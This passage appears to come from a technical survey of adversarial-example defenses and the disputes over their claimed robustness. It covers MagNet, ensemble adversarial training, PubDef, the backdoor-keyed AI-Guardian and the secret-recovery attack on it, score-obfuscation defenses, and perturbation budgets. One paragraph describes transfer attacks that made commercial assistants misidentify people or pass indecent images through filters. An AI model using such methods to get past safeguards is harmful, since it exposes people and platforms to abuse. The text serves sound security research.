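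They then tried the images on 16 other autoencoders, which stood in for the defender's. The attack succeeded on 99% of handwritten digits and 100% of CIFAR-10 images. It also produced a wrong label chosen by the attacker, whereas Meng and Chen had tested only the easier attack, in which any wrong label counts as success. On digits, the mean L2 distance from the original images rose from 1.64 without MagNet to 2.25 with it. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 0.30 to 0.45.

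Carlini and Wagner's attack on MagNet stayed within the gray-box threat model, because an attacker who knows the defense's structure and training set can train copies of it. The attack's larger perturbations don't support the robustness claim, since Meng and Chen's definition of an adversarial example sets no limit on perturbation size. However, Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild the CIFAR-10 version from the MagNet paper's description because the published code covered only digits.

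The weaker black-box claim lasted a few months longer. Meng and Chen had trained MagNet on no adversarial images, and they conjectured that its results would extend to attacks they had not tried. Their tests covered L0, L2 and L∞. In *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) used L1, the sum of the absolute changes to all values. They computed their images on the undefended classifier, which didn't require knowing that MagNet was there, and the images easily got past MagNet on both digits and CIFAR-10.

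Carlini and Wagner concluded from the case that anyone who claims gray-box security should test the defense with attacks computed on a copy of it. Transferring adversarial images from an undefended model is easier to set up but underestimates the attacker. For example, the preliminary experiments in *RobustBlack* (2024) test an adversarially trained network against nine transfer attacks computed on networks with ordinary training. If such an attack fails, that is little evidence that the defense would withstand an attacker who trains a robust substitute.

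### Ensemble adversarial training

The best evidence for a masking argument comes from *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017), a paper that proposes a defense. It re-examined an ImageNet network that Kurakin and others had trained on single-step adversarial images. Kurakin's team had concluded that the network would also resist black-box attackers, because it resisted single-step attacks and multi-step attacks rarely transferred between models.

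Training of this kind rewards a network for a low loss on the images that the single-step attack produces. A network can get there by becoming robust. It can also get there by bending its loss surface near each image, so that the single step goes in a useless direction. Tramèr and colleagues found signs of the second at a budget of 16/256:

| Attack on the single-step-trained network | Images misclassified |
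|---|---|
| None | 22.0% |
| Single step, network's own gradient | 26.6% |
| Single step, computed on a different, undefended network | 36.3% |
| Small random step, then a single step with the network's own gradient | 64.8% |

Images made using another network caused more errors than images made using the network's own gradient, and taking a small random step before computing the gradient more than doubled the error, to 64.8%. Adversarial images still existed, but the gradient at the starting point no longer led to them. The transferred images refute the black-box conclusion. The random-step result explains why the earlier tests looked so good, but that attack requires access to the network's weights.

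Ensemble adversarial training computes some of its adversarial examples on other networks whose weights stay fixed. The network being trained can't weaken those examples by distorting its own loss surface, so training rewards that distortion less. Tramèr and colleagues claim "strong robustness to black-box attacks" for the resulting models. Their appendix defines the attacker they have in mind as non-interactive, meaning one who knows the architecture and training procedure and can obtain similar data, but can't see the weights or query the model.

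Their best network misclassified 20.2% of ordinary images and 27.0% under the strongest of 20 transfer attacks. An undefended network of the same design misclassified 44.4% under attack, and one with single-step training 34.5%. The 27.0% would be higher if an image counted as an error whenever any of the 20 attacks succeeded on it. They computed these attacks on undefended networks, but they also tested one ensemble-trained network on attack images computed on another and found that it was not vulnerable to them.

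Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that ensemble adversarial training fails against white-box attackers, with error rates similar to those of the earlier network trained on single-step attacks. Athalye and colleagues therefore left it out of their 2018 study of ICLR defenses, which covered only defenses that claimed white-box robustness. That was the right decision, since a white-box attack would have confirmed what Tramèr and colleagues had already conceded. The white-box failure also doesn't show that the black-box results came from gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues compared the loss a single-step attack could achieve with the loss an iterative attack found. The single-step attack achieved 19% of the iterative attack's loss on an ordinary network, 7% after single-step training, and 13% to 18% after ensemble training, so most of the masking had gone.

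The claim has to stand or fall on attacks by someone without the weights. Tramèr and colleagues prove a bound on the error against a future attacker:

$$\text{future error} \;\le\; \text{training error} + \text{discrepancy} + \text{terms that shrink with more data}$$

Training error here means the error on the adversarial images used in training, and the discrepancy measures how much the ranking of models by robustness changes under the new attack. The bound guarantees little against a new transfer attack that behaves unlike the old ones.

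An early test was a 2017 NIPS competition where entrants submitted attacks without access to the defenses. The ensemble-trained network came first of 70 in the opening round, with 95.3% accuracy on deliberately easy images. Tramèr and colleagues then published its weights, and most of the final entries built on it. The guided denoiser won the final on average accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% under some attacks. The entry with the highest worst-case accuracy randomly altered images before passing them to the ensemble-trained network. It was at least 53.6% accurate against every attack, including some computed with the published weights.

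Stronger transfer attacks followed. In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) reasoned that an adversarial image is often tuned too closely to the regions that the source network relies on. They optimized the image over many shifted copies, which they approximated by blurring the gradient with a fixed kernel at each step. Their best attack used only four undefended networks and fooled eight defenses 82% of the time on average. This attacker fits the non-interactive definition, so the result bears on black-box claims in a way that no white-box attack could. However, the average doesn't show how often the attack fooled ensemble adversarial training specifically.

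Under Tramèr and colleagues' definitions, attackers who send queries are also black-box attackers, but the experiments don't cover them and the abstract doesn't exclude them. The paper describes how such an attack might work: if the model returns confidence scores, an attacker can estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and watching the scores, and then run the random-step attack. A white-box break is therefore good evidence about how the defense would fare against an attacker who sees scores, but much weaker evidence about one who sees only labels.

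### Nine defenses against an attacker with a substitute

Experiments can partly answer whether white-box breaks predict black-box ones. In *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin tested nine recent defenses, most from major conferences. Tramèr and others had already broken four of the nine with white-box attacks in a 2020 study, and Mahmood and colleagues asked whether such defenses might still work against a weaker, black-box attacker.

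Mahmood and colleagues tested defenses against two attackers, each of whom trained a substitute network. One trained it on the defender's training images with their original labels. The other, whom they called adaptive, sent the images to the defended model and trained on the labels it returned, so that the substitute would imitate the defense. They gave the adaptive attacker between 1% and 100% of the training images. Each attacker then ran six standard attacks on the substitute and submitted the resulting images to the defense. The score for a defense was its accuracy under an attack minus an undefended network's accuracy under the same attack.

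Seven of the nine defenses improved accuracy by less than 25 points on each dataset against the adaptive attacker with all the data. These are their CIFAR-10 figures for the attacker who doesn't query, using an iterative attack with momentum that accepts any wrong label:

| Defense | Accuracy under attack, compared with no defense | Accuracy on ordinary images, compared with no defense |
|---|---|---|
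| Buffer zones (8 networks) | +50.8 points | −17.1 points |
| The Odds Are Odd | +23.3 | −21.4 |
| BaRT (1 transformation) | +8.9 | −7.1 |
| Distribution classifier | +1.6 | −9.6 |
| Feature distillation | +1.0 | −21.5 |
| Ensemble diversity | +0.1 | +1.5 |
| k-winners-take-all | +0.1 | −5.3 |
| Error-correcting codes | −0.3 | −3.7 |
| ComDefend | −2.0 | −4.3 |

The undefended network had 38.4% accuracy under this attack and 92.8% on ordinary images.

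Three of the four defenses that Tramèr's group had broken (ensemble diversity, k-winners-take-all and error-correcting codes) gave essentially no protection here either. The fourth, The Odds Are Odd, raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by 31.9 points against the adaptive attacker with all the training images, although an attacker with the weights can evade it almost completely. Its average gain on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, was only 2.3 points. A white-box break is a fair reason to doubt a black-box claim, but it doesn't prove the claim false.

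The results for buffer zones need more caution. That defense runs several networks, each behind a different secret transformation, and rejects an image unless all of them agree. Mahmood and van Dijk helped invent it, and the new study reuses the attack settings from their earlier paper. The adaptive attacker also discards every image the defense rejects, instead of learning from the rejections. Mahmood and colleagues acknowledge they don't know whether using those images would strengthen the attack. The substitute was a small network with four convolutional layers, and a larger one might have imitated the defenses better.

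The study also suggests how much the substitute argument depends on access to training data. With 1% of the training images (500), the adaptive attacker left the undefended CIFAR-10 network at 79.3% accuracy. An attacker with all 50,000 images reduced it to 38.4% without sending any queries. A critic who trains a substitute on the full dataset is therefore making an important assumption, and should check that the defense's robustness claim covers attackers with that much data, as MagNet's does. Mahmood and colleagues are careful to say that their "aim is not to claim any defense is broken."

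### A defense against public models only

Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) make a much narrower claim in *PubDef* and build a defense to match it. They call the white-box threat model unrealistic and complain that it forces defenders to sacrifice too much accuracy on ordinary images. One of them, David Wagner, also co-wrote the attack on MagNet.

Sitawarin and colleagues assume an attacker who can download every public model for the same task and run any known attack on it. The attacker can't train or fine-tune a network, and can submit one or more images but can't run an attack that needs many queries. They leave the excluded attacks to other protections, such as keeping the weights secret and monitoring for suspicious queries.

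Sitawarin and colleagues treat the contest between attacker and defender as a game in which the attacker has a finite number of moves, because the lists of public models and known attacks are fixed. In a small version, the attacker picks one of four public models to run PGD on. A defender who trains four networks, one against each model, and chooses among them at random in the best proportions gets an average accuracy of 73.0%. A single network trained against all four models gets at least 90% whichever one the attacker picks. PubDef takes the second approach, training one network on PGD images from three or four public models. These are chosen to cover the main ways of training a model: ordinary training, adversarial training in L∞ or L2, and training against blur, noise and similar corruptions.

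They tested it with 11 attacks on each of 24 public models, 264 combinations in all, and reported the most damaging one. On ImageNet, PubDef kept about 62% accuracy, compared with 36% for the best adversarially trained network of the same design. The CIFAR-10 results show both the strength and the narrowness of the defense:

| CIFAR-10 network | Ordinary images | Strongest of 264 transfer attacks | Attack with 1,000 queries |
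|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.3% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 85.3% | 68.8% | 67.3% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 8.8% |
| Adversarially trained, with random noise added to inputs | 85.0% | – | 78.9% |
| PubDef, with random noise added to inputs | 88.9% | – | 79.8% |

White-box PGD reduces PubDef's accuracy to 0%, as Sitawarin and colleagues report in their own paper. This doesn't contradict their claim, which covers only black-box attacks. It also doesn't mean that gradient masking produced the 88.6% accuracy under those attacks, since PGD succeeds using the network's own gradients.

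Other things do limit the claim. Sitawarin and colleagues describe the robustness as almost free, and without the noise, accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images does fall by only 0.2 points. But a company that also needs protection from query attacks has to add the noise, which shrinks the defense's advantage over adversarial training on ordinary images from 10.8 points to 3.9. The 88.6% figure is also for one attack at a time. The threat model lets the attacker submit more than one image, and trying several of the 264 versions of a picture should work better than submitting one.

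The defense also depends on the defender knowing what kinds of public models exist. It lost only 1.7 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 against public models and attacks it had not trained on. The loss was sometimes much larger when Sitawarin and colleagues left a whole kind of model out of training. Accuracy fell to 60.1% without the L2 models and to 56.9% without the corruption-trained ones, both lower than the accuracy of plain adversarial training. A new kind of public model might have a similar effect.

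The assumption that the attacker can't train a network is the weakest part. On CIFAR-10, where anyone can download the training set, it holds only because the threat model stipulates it. It is more plausible for a company with private data, although Sitawarin and colleagues concede that a well-funded attacker could assemble a dataset and train a private substitute. If that attacker published the substitute, it would become a public model, and attackers with no skill or money could use it within the threat model. The most informative further test would be an attack computed on a second copy of PubDef, as Carlini and Wagner recommend. It would show what would happen if somebody released such a copy, though a successful attack wouldn't refute the claim because it would fall outside the stated threat model.

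### Are narrow claims worth making?

A narrow claim is useful if real attackers resemble the one it describes. There is now good evidence that this holds for attacks transferred from public models. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) attacked commercial assistants that answer questions about images, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2, without access to their weights or architecture. They ran ordinary PGD on a group of public CLIP models to make images that look normal to a person but would register as something else, then submitted them to the assistants.

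Zhang and colleagues made hundreds of attempts to get assistants to misidentify people or let indecent images past a filter, with success rates from 22% to 100% across six models. They used no new technique, to establish a lower bound on what an attacker can do. They add that a real attacker could test several versions in private and publish only one that works. This attacker is close to the one in PubDef's threat model, and a defense that stopped only this attacker would be worth having. But PubDef is a method for classifiers with a fixed list of labels, and its results don't show that it would protect an assistant that can describe anything.

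In the same study, Zhang and colleagues note that images meant to make a model misperceive something transfer consistently, while images meant to make it ignore its instructions or safety training transfer unreliably. A critic who has shown that one kind of attack transfers therefore can't assume that the other does.

A defender who claims only black-box robustness should still publish the white-box result, because it shows how much the defense depends on keeping the weights secret. If the weights leaked to an attacker who had been working from an independently trained copy, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network would lose about 18 points of accuracy, and PubDef would lose all 88.6. A company that runs its model only on its own servers may accept that risk, but one that ships the model inside a phone or a car probably shouldn't, since buyers can take the device apart and extract the weights.

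## May an attacker use queries to recover what a defense keeps secret?

A company that keeps its model on its own servers still has to respond to the images customers send, and an attacker may be able to work out a secret from enough responses. In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues accept a secret only if queries can't reveal it. Whether queries can reveal a secret can depend on what the responses contain, which was the point of dispute over a defense called AI-Guardian.

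### A backdoor as a secret key

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that someone trains into a network so that it gives a particular answer when a particular trigger appears in the input. Zhu, Zhang and Chen (2023) noticed in *AI-Guardian* that when an image carries both a trigger and an adversarial perturbation, the network usually follows the trigger. So they planted a backdoor on purpose and had the server add the trigger to every image it receives. The paper appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference.

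The secret consists of a mask $M$, which is 0 at the pixels the server overwrites and 1 elsewhere, a pattern $Z$ that it writes there, and a permutation $P$ that shuffles the class labels. Adding the trigger turns an image $x$ into

$$t(x) = M \cdot x + (1-M)\cdot Z$$

Training teaches the network $f$ to give an ordinary image its correct label $y$, and to give the same image with the trigger the shuffled label $P(y)$. A triggered 3 might always come out as a 7, for example. The server then reverses the shuffle, so the defended system is

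$$g(x) = P^{-1}\big[f(t(x))\big]$$

Many backdoors send every triggered image to one label. That would be useless here, because the server could not tell which label to restore.

Zhu and colleagues report that AI-Guardian cut the average success rate of attacks from 97.3% to 3.2% and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by only 0.9%. They also tried to reconstruct the trigger with existing methods for backdoored networks, but failed. They list the need to keep triggers secure as a limitation, but did not expect it to cause much trouble. They argue that the server stores and applies the trigger, so "attackers need to hack the server to obtain it" (quoted in Carlini, 2023, *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*).

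### Recovering the mask, the permutation and the pattern

Carlini worked with MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. In his threat model, the attacker has the network $f$, including its weights, but not the trigger or the permutation. The attacker can also send images to the defended system and read its raw score for each of the ten digits.

The attacker recovers the mask first. The server overwrites the masked pixels, so changing one of them in the input can't affect the output. The attacker sends an all-black image, then 784 images that each have a single pixel lit, for 785 queries in total. A pixel is masked if lighting it leaves every score exactly as it was for the black image, and unmasked if lighting it changes a score, for example from 2.310 to 2.304 for the digit 1. The system would probably answer "1" in both cases, so the label alone would not distinguish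 them.

Recovering the permutation $P$ takes no queries. Training makes $f$ change its answer from $y$ to $P(y)$ when the trigger covers a few pixels, so pushing images of class $y$ toward $P(y)$ should be unusually easy. For each pair of digits, Carlini ran ten steps of PGD to find a single perturbation that turns images of the first digit into the second. Ten steps are too few to succeed unless the change is easy. The easiest target for each digit was its shuffled label, $P(y)$.

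That leaves the pattern. The attacker can now imitate the whole defense except for $Z$, and looks for the pattern $Z'$ that makes the imitation's scores match the server's:

$$\min_{Z'} \sum_x \Big\| g(x) - P^{-1}\big[f(M\cdot x + (1-M)\cdot Z')\big] \Big\|$$

This needs gradients only through the attacker's own copy of $f$. Each answer contains ten numbers and the pattern has at most 784 unknown values, so about 80 answers are enough. The attacker already has 785 from the first step. An earlier version, which guessed the pattern without gradients, needed hundreds of thousands of queries. The methods that failed for Zhu and colleagues had a harder task because they had no defended system to compare with the network.

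Carlini tested each step on 100 newly trained models and recovered the secret perfectly every time. An attacker who knows the whole secret can use PGD against the defense as against any other white-box model. The attacker also needs to make the 785 queries only once, because the recovered trigger works for every image they want to alter afterwards.

### 98%, 92%, 8% and 0%

Carlini reports a targeted success rate of 92% and an accuracy of 0% on the models Zhu and colleagues released, with an L∞ budget of 0.25. In his introduction, he describes the result as a fall in robustness "from a claimed 98% to just 8%".

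The 92% is the share of images that received the particular wrong label the attacker wanted. The model also misclassified the remaining 8%, so by the usual definition AI-Guardian's robust accuracy is 0%.

The 98% is presumably the share of attacks that failed in one of the original experiments, since the average success rate of 3.2% means that 96.8% failed on average. If any wrong label counted as a success in those attacks, the fair comparison is between 98% and 0%, and Carlini's summary understates his result.

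### Does the attack need too much?

Zhu and colleagues acknowledged that the attack fools their defense. They also shared their code with Carlini and commented on a draft of his paper. But in August 2023, Shengzhi Zhang told The Register, a technology news site, that the attack needs the model's confidence scores, which a real service may not return. Zhang also described a new version of the defense, which Carlini's experiments don't cover.

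The objection is correct about Carlini's published attack. Its first step depends on tiny changes in the scores, and its third step fits the pattern to the scores. A company worried enough to install AI-Guardian might well return only labels.

Carlini writes that he attacked AI-Guardian "under the threat model studied by the original paper", but he doesn't show that Zhu and colleagues had allowed access to scores. GPT-4 wrote all the code for the attack and drafted parts of the paper from his instructions, which he printed alongside the text. In the instructions for the threat model, he says the AI-Guardian paper allows the attacker access to $f$, then adds the scores with the words "But we do get". GPT-4 rewrote this to say that the attacker "is granted" the scores, without saying by whom. The paper then explains why a defender might publish $f$, but not why a server would return scores.

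However, Zhu and colleagues' poster summarizing AI-Guardian sets no limit on what the server returns and requires only that the trigger stay secure. Its claim therefore covers servers that return scores, and Carlini refuted it for those servers. He also refuted the statement that an attacker would have to hack the server, since he got the trigger from a system that was working as designed. His published attack does not settle whether the claim holds for a server that returns only labels.

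Even if the scores were hidden, the original 3.2% would not be trustworthy, because the attacks in that evaluation were failing for reasons unrelated to secrecy. Zhu and colleagues reported that attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time even with an L∞ budget of 2.0, twice the full range of pixel values. Carlini points out that this is impossible for a working attack. One standard attack on digits succeeded 20% of the time at a budget of 0.75 but less than 10% of the time at 1.0, although the larger budget allows every image that the smaller one does.

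An attacker who sees only labels could also find an image balanced between two labels, where changing a single pixel can change the label, and use it to test which pixels matter. That would take more queries, and Carlini reports no such experiment. The attacker could also run an existing label-only attack directly on the defended system, without recovering the secret. Carlini also mentions an attack on AI-Guardian that used no queries and "worked well, but not as well as the query attack". It would avoid Zhang's objection entirely, but Carlini gives neither its method nor its success rate, so it is weak evidence.

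AI-Guardian does poorly on the guide's other condition, that the defender can easily replace a secret. The trigger is trained into $f$, so replacing a stolen one requires retraining the network. Carlini adds that Zhu and colleagues never defined the set of possible triggers and only suggested trying different patterns. Without that definition, nobody can calculate how hard a trigger is to guess.

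### Scores that mislead the attacker

Some services have to return scores because their customers use them. Sizhe Chen and colleagues proposed a defense for these services, called AAA, in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (2022). It leaves the label unchanged but alters the scores to mislead anyone who uses them to search for adversarial images.

A score-based attack tracks the margin $\mathcal{L}$, the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other. The attacker makes a small change to the image, keeps it if the margin shrinks, and succeeds once the margin falls below zero. AAA alters the margin that the attacker sees. As Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) explain in *Dashed Line Defense*, the first version, AAA-linear, divided the margins into intervals of length τ and reversed their order within each interval. With τ = 6, an attacker who lowers the true margin from 5 to 4 sees it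 rise from 1 to 2, and so discards the change.

After a reviewer's comment, it became clear that an attacker could simply look for higher reported margins instead. The second version, AAA-sine, therefore mixes rising and falling stretches. Its formula simplifies to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reported}} = \mathcal{L} + 0.7\,\tau \sin(2\pi \mathcal{L}/\tau)$$

Fu and colleagues got past it by changing direction whenever the search stalled. With τ = 6, an attacker who starts at a true margin of 5.5 and searches for lower reported margins gets stuck at a true margin near 4.3, where the reported margin reaches a low of about 0.2. Searching for higher reported margins then brings the true margin down to about 1.7, where the reported margin peaks at 5.8. Switching back to lower reported margins brings the true margin to zero.

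They tested this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the classifier had labeled correctly, with an L∞ budget of 0.05 and 2,500 queries per image. They also proposed their own replacement, Dashed Line Defense (DLD). These are the accuracies for one of their three classifiers:

| Attacker's rule | No defense | AAA-linear | AAA-sine | DLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only changes that lower the reported margin | 3.1% | 79.9% | 61.7% | 76.4% |
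| Reverse direction when the search stalls | 6.9% | 17.5% | 41.5% | 77.7% |
| Accept a worse change half the time | 32.4% | 76.7% | 62.1% | 69.4% |
| Accept worse changes less and less often | 61.5% | 68.5% | 62.6% | 66.3% |

The direction-reversing attacker sees the same scores as the standard one and has the same number of queries. Zhang's objection therefore cannot be used to defend AAA, which is designed for services that return scores. According to Fu and colleagues, AAA-sine was also claimed to resist adaptive attacks, and the drop in accuracy from 61.7% to 41.5% counts against that claim. The break is only partial, since the undefended classifier kept 3.1%, but 41.5% is an upper bound on the defense's accuracy under adaptive attack, and this attack is simple.

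DLD's results look better than they are. Its lowest accuracy, 66.3%, comes from an attack so weak that it left even the undefended classifier at 61.5%. The defense also has a flaw that none of the four attacks exploits. Take a true margin $\mathcal{L}$ in the first interval, between 0 and τ. DLD reports one of two values,

$$h\tau + (1-h)\,\mathcal{L} \qquad \text{or} \qquad h\tau - h\,\mathcal{L}$$

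and alternates between the formulas over narrow bands of $\mathcal{L}$. Fu and colleagues argue that the attacker can't tell which formula produced a given answer. But the first never gives less than $h\tau$ and the second never gives more, so an attacker who knows $h$ and τ can tell immediately. With their settings of $h$ = 0.3 and τ = 6, the dividing value is 1.8. DLD reports a true margin of 2 as either 3.2 or 1.2, and the attacker recovers it as (3.2 − 1.8)/0.7 or (1.8 − 1.2)/0.3. The other intervals work the same way. An attacker who undoes the distortion like this can run the standard attack on the true margins, as if the defense were absent.

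A company could choose its own $h$ and τ and keep them secret, but an attacker could probably estimate both from how the reported margin jumps between the formulas. Choosing the formula at random for each query would be worse. Fu and colleagues explain that the attacker could repeat a query until both values appear, then follow the higher one. They say this takes five queries on average when the two formulas are equally likely, but it takes three.

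### What a threat model has to specify about outputs

The value of both AI-Guardian and DLD depends on whether the attacker sees labels or scores. Returning only labels would block Carlini's published attack on AI-Guardian, but it would make DLD pointless, since DLD never changes a label and, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge, does nothing against label-only attacks.

If the attacker sees scores, their precision matters too. The code for an early version of the mask recovery treated two answers as the same if they differed by less than 0.0001. A server that rounds its scores to two decimals would hide many of the differences this test relies on, so a claim tested with rounded scores doesn't extend to a server that returns scores at full precision.

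Authors who rely on hidden scores should also compare their defense with an undefended model that returns only labels. Hiding scores stops score-based attacks on any model, so without that comparison readers can't tell how much protection the defense itself adds.

The threat model must also state which parts of the defense are secret and whether the attacker has the underlying network $f$. Carlini needed $f$ for two of his three steps, and Zhang's reported objection concerned only the scores. A company that hides its scores for security would probably not publish $f$ either, so an attacker would have to train a substitute before trying to recover the permutation or the pattern. Any limit on queries should cover the attacker's total as well as the number per image, because an attacker needs to recover AI-Guardian's secret only once.

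## When does an attack exceed the allowed perturbation?

Disputes over the perturbation budget should be the easiest to settle, because anyone with the original and altered images can measure the difference between them. They persist partly because the two sides measure different things, such as a maximum and an average, two different distances, or the same distance on two pixel scales. Some defense papers state no budget. In other cases, both sides accept the measurement but disagree about whether perturbations within the budget are worth defending against.

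### Converting one budget into another

Take a change δ to an image of $n$ numbers, and write L1 for the sum of the absolute changes. Then

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{n}\,\|\delta\|_\infty, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 \le \|\delta\|_1 \le \sqrt{n}\,\|\delta\|_2$$

The lower limits apply when only one number changes, and the upper limits when all of them change equally. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, so $\sqrt{n}$ is about 55.4. An MNIST digit has 784, so $\sqrt{n}$ is 28. That gives the following maximum changes:

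| Budget | Largest L∞ change | Largest L2 change | Largest L1 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 27.7 |
| MNIST, L∞ 0.3 | 0.3 | 8.4 | 235 |

Neither CIFAR-10 budget contains the other. Shifting every value by 8/255 uses the full L∞ budget but exceeds the L2 budget more than threefold. Shifting a single value by 0.5 stays within the L2 budget but is about 16 times what the L∞ budget allows. A defense can therefore withstand attacks within one budget and fail against attacks within the other. Some perturbed images satisfy both budgets, such as any in which at most 254 values shift by 8/255 and the rest are unchanged.

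A guarantee at L2 1.74 would imply one at L∞ 8/255. Conversely, an L∞ guarantee would have to reach 0.5 to cover every L2 change of 0.5, but no classifier can be robust at L∞ 0.5, as explained below.

Pixel scales cause a simpler kind of confusion. Mądry and colleagues give their budget as 0.3 for MNIST, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 8 for CIFAR-10, on a scale from 0 to 255. On the 0-to-255 scale, the MNIST budget is 76.5, almost ten times the CIFAR-10 budget. Some networks take pixel values from −1 to 1, where the CIFAR-10 budget becomes 0.063. An attacker who used 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1 would double the budget.

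Averages are harder to convert. Let $d(x)$ be the distance from an image $x$ to the nearest image that the classifier gets wrong, with $d(x) = 0$ if it already gets $x$ wrong. Then

$$\text{robust accuracy at } \varepsilon = \Pr\big[\,d(x) > \varepsilon\,\big]$$

A median distance of 1 means a robust accuracy of about 50% at a budget of 1. A mean distance of 1 gives much less information about robust accuracy. If nine images out of ten have a distance of 0.1 and the tenth has 9.1, the mean is 1, but robust accuracy at a budget of 0.5 is only 10%. So the mean distances in Carlini and Wagner's study of ten detectors could not show how the detectors would do under a fixed budget. AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Targeted Attack Track)* (2018) had no fixed budget and used the median L2 distance as its score.

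### The gray image

When pixel values run from 0 to 1, no value is more than 0.5 away from 0.5. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.5 can therefore turn every picture in the test set into the same plain gray square. The classifier has to give that square one label, which is right for the pictures of one class and wrong for all the others:

$$\text{robust accuracy at } 0.5 \;\le\; \max_c \Pr[\,y = c\,]$$

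For CIFAR-10, with ten classes of equal size, the limit is 10%. It holds however the classifier works and whatever the attacker knows. (A detector escapes this limit, because it can reject the gray square.)

High accuracy at 0.5 therefore suggests that the attack is faulty. Mądry and colleagues used this argument in 2017 against an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) used it against the 92.66% accuracy reported at 0.5 for a defense called Sabre. The check takes one image and no optimization, so researchers can run it on their own defense before publishing.

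Similar limits apply to other distances. If two images with different labels are a distance $d$ apart, the image halfway between them is within $d/2$ of both, and any label the classifier gives it will be wrong for at least one of them. Carlini and colleagues note that the median L2 distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar image of a different digit is less than 9, and conclude that nobody can claim robustness beyond that. By the halfway argument, conflicts begin at half that distance, about 4.5.

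### An L1 attack on an L∞ claim

Mądry and colleagues trained a network on MNIST digits altered by PGD with an L∞ budget of 0.3. It kept 89.3% accuracy under their strongest white-box attack, which ran 100 steps from each of 20 starting points. They then invited others to beat that attack in a public contest, the *mnist challenge* (2017). Entrants could change each pixel by at most 0.3, and the organizers' code checked every submission against that limit.

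Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Breaking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, called the limit unrealistic and attacked without it. They used the elastic-net attack, which adds an L1 term to Carlini and Wagner's attack and minimizes

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|x'-x\|_1 + c\cdot\ell(x')$$

Here $\ell$ and its confidence setting are the same as in Carlini and Wagner's attack. The β term makes the change sparse, so the attack alters a few pixels by a lot instead of many by a little. Lu and colleagues explain in their study of MagNet that at each step the attack resets any pixel that would have moved by less than β and pulls the others back by β.

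Sharma and Chen computed the images on three undefended networks and transferred them to Mądry's network. These are their results on 1,000 digits when any wrong label counts as a success. The last row shows the most that a budget of 0.3 would have allowed:

| Attack | Success | Mean L∞ | Mean L2 | Mean L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic-net, confidence 10 | 39.9% | 0.80 | 2.64 | 19.2 |
| Elastic-net, confidence 30 | 94.5% | 0.97 | 4.19 | 34.3 |
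| Elastic-net, confidence 50 | 99.6% | 1.00 | 5.84 | 57.7 |
| PGD with a budget of 0.8 | 99.9% | 0.80 | 13.27 | 270.5 |
| Limit under L∞ 0.3 | – | 0.30 | 8.4 | 235 |

The attack does not refute the 89.3% claim, which already allows for failures on more than 10% of the images. These L∞ figures are averages, so a few of the successful images might have stayed within the 0.3 limit. But no pixel can change by more than 1, so for the mean to reach 0.97, at most about 4% of the successful images can have stayed within it.

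In the L2 and L1 columns, however, the successful elastic-net images changed less than the contest permitted. An entrant could have shifted every pixel by 0.3, for a total change of 235, but could not use these images, whose total change was about 34 at confidence 30. Sharma and Chen conclude that their results "call into question the use of L∞ as a sole measure for visual distortion", which is a fair reading of the table. Their claim that the images look only slightly altered rests on a few sample pictures, not on a test with viewers. The final version of the paper replaces "Breaking" in the title with "Attacking", which describes the result better.

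Whether Mądry and colleagues claimed more than L∞ robustness depends on the version of their paper. In the abstract of an early version, they promised a type of guarantee that "would protect against any adversary". The 2018 ICLR version instead has "a well-defined class of adversaries", and its introduction gives the L∞ limits of 0.3 and 8. In the body of both versions, they define the permitted changes by L∞ and leave better measures of visual similarity to future research. A reader could have expected protection against Sharma and Chen's attack from the early abstract alone, but not after reading the whole paper.

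The attack is more direct evidence against Mądry and colleagues' remark that the MNIST network also keeps "quite good accuracy" against L2 changes as large as 4.5, which they based on PGD tests. Sharma and Chen fooled the network on 94.5% of the digits with a mean L2 change of 4.19. The mean doesn't show how many of those changes were under 4.5, but the two results are hard to reconcile unless PGD was a poor L2 attack on this network.

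The closest thing to a reply from the defense's side is in the 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues, which Mądry and his coauthor Dimitris Tsipras helped write. The guide cites Sharma and Chen as researchers who "explicitly step outside of the threat model", which makes their result useful but not a break. Athalye and colleagues reached the same conclusion a year earlier. Their own attacks did not invalidate the L∞ claim, and they cite Sharma and Chen to support the point that training only on L∞ perturbations gives limited robustness to other kinds.

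Attackers who kept to the limit made little progress. When Mądry and colleagues released the contest network's weights in late 2017, PGD with 50 restarts reduced its accuracy to 89.62%. The best attack on the leaderboard, from August 2021, reduced it to 88.00%.

Mądry and colleagues could not have answered the objection simply by training with a larger budget. Sharma and Chen trained with budgets of 0.4 and above, and accuracy fell to about 11% even on unaltered digits. At most of these budgets it was 11.35%, the share of 1s in the test set, which suggests that the network answered "1" every time. Failure is inevitable at budgets of 0.5 and above, because an attacker can turn any digit into the same gray image. It is not inevitable at 0.4. If a digit is drawn in pure black and white, the attacker can raise black pixels only to 0.4 and lower white ones only to 0.6, so a classifier that rounded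 every pixel first would recover the original exactly.

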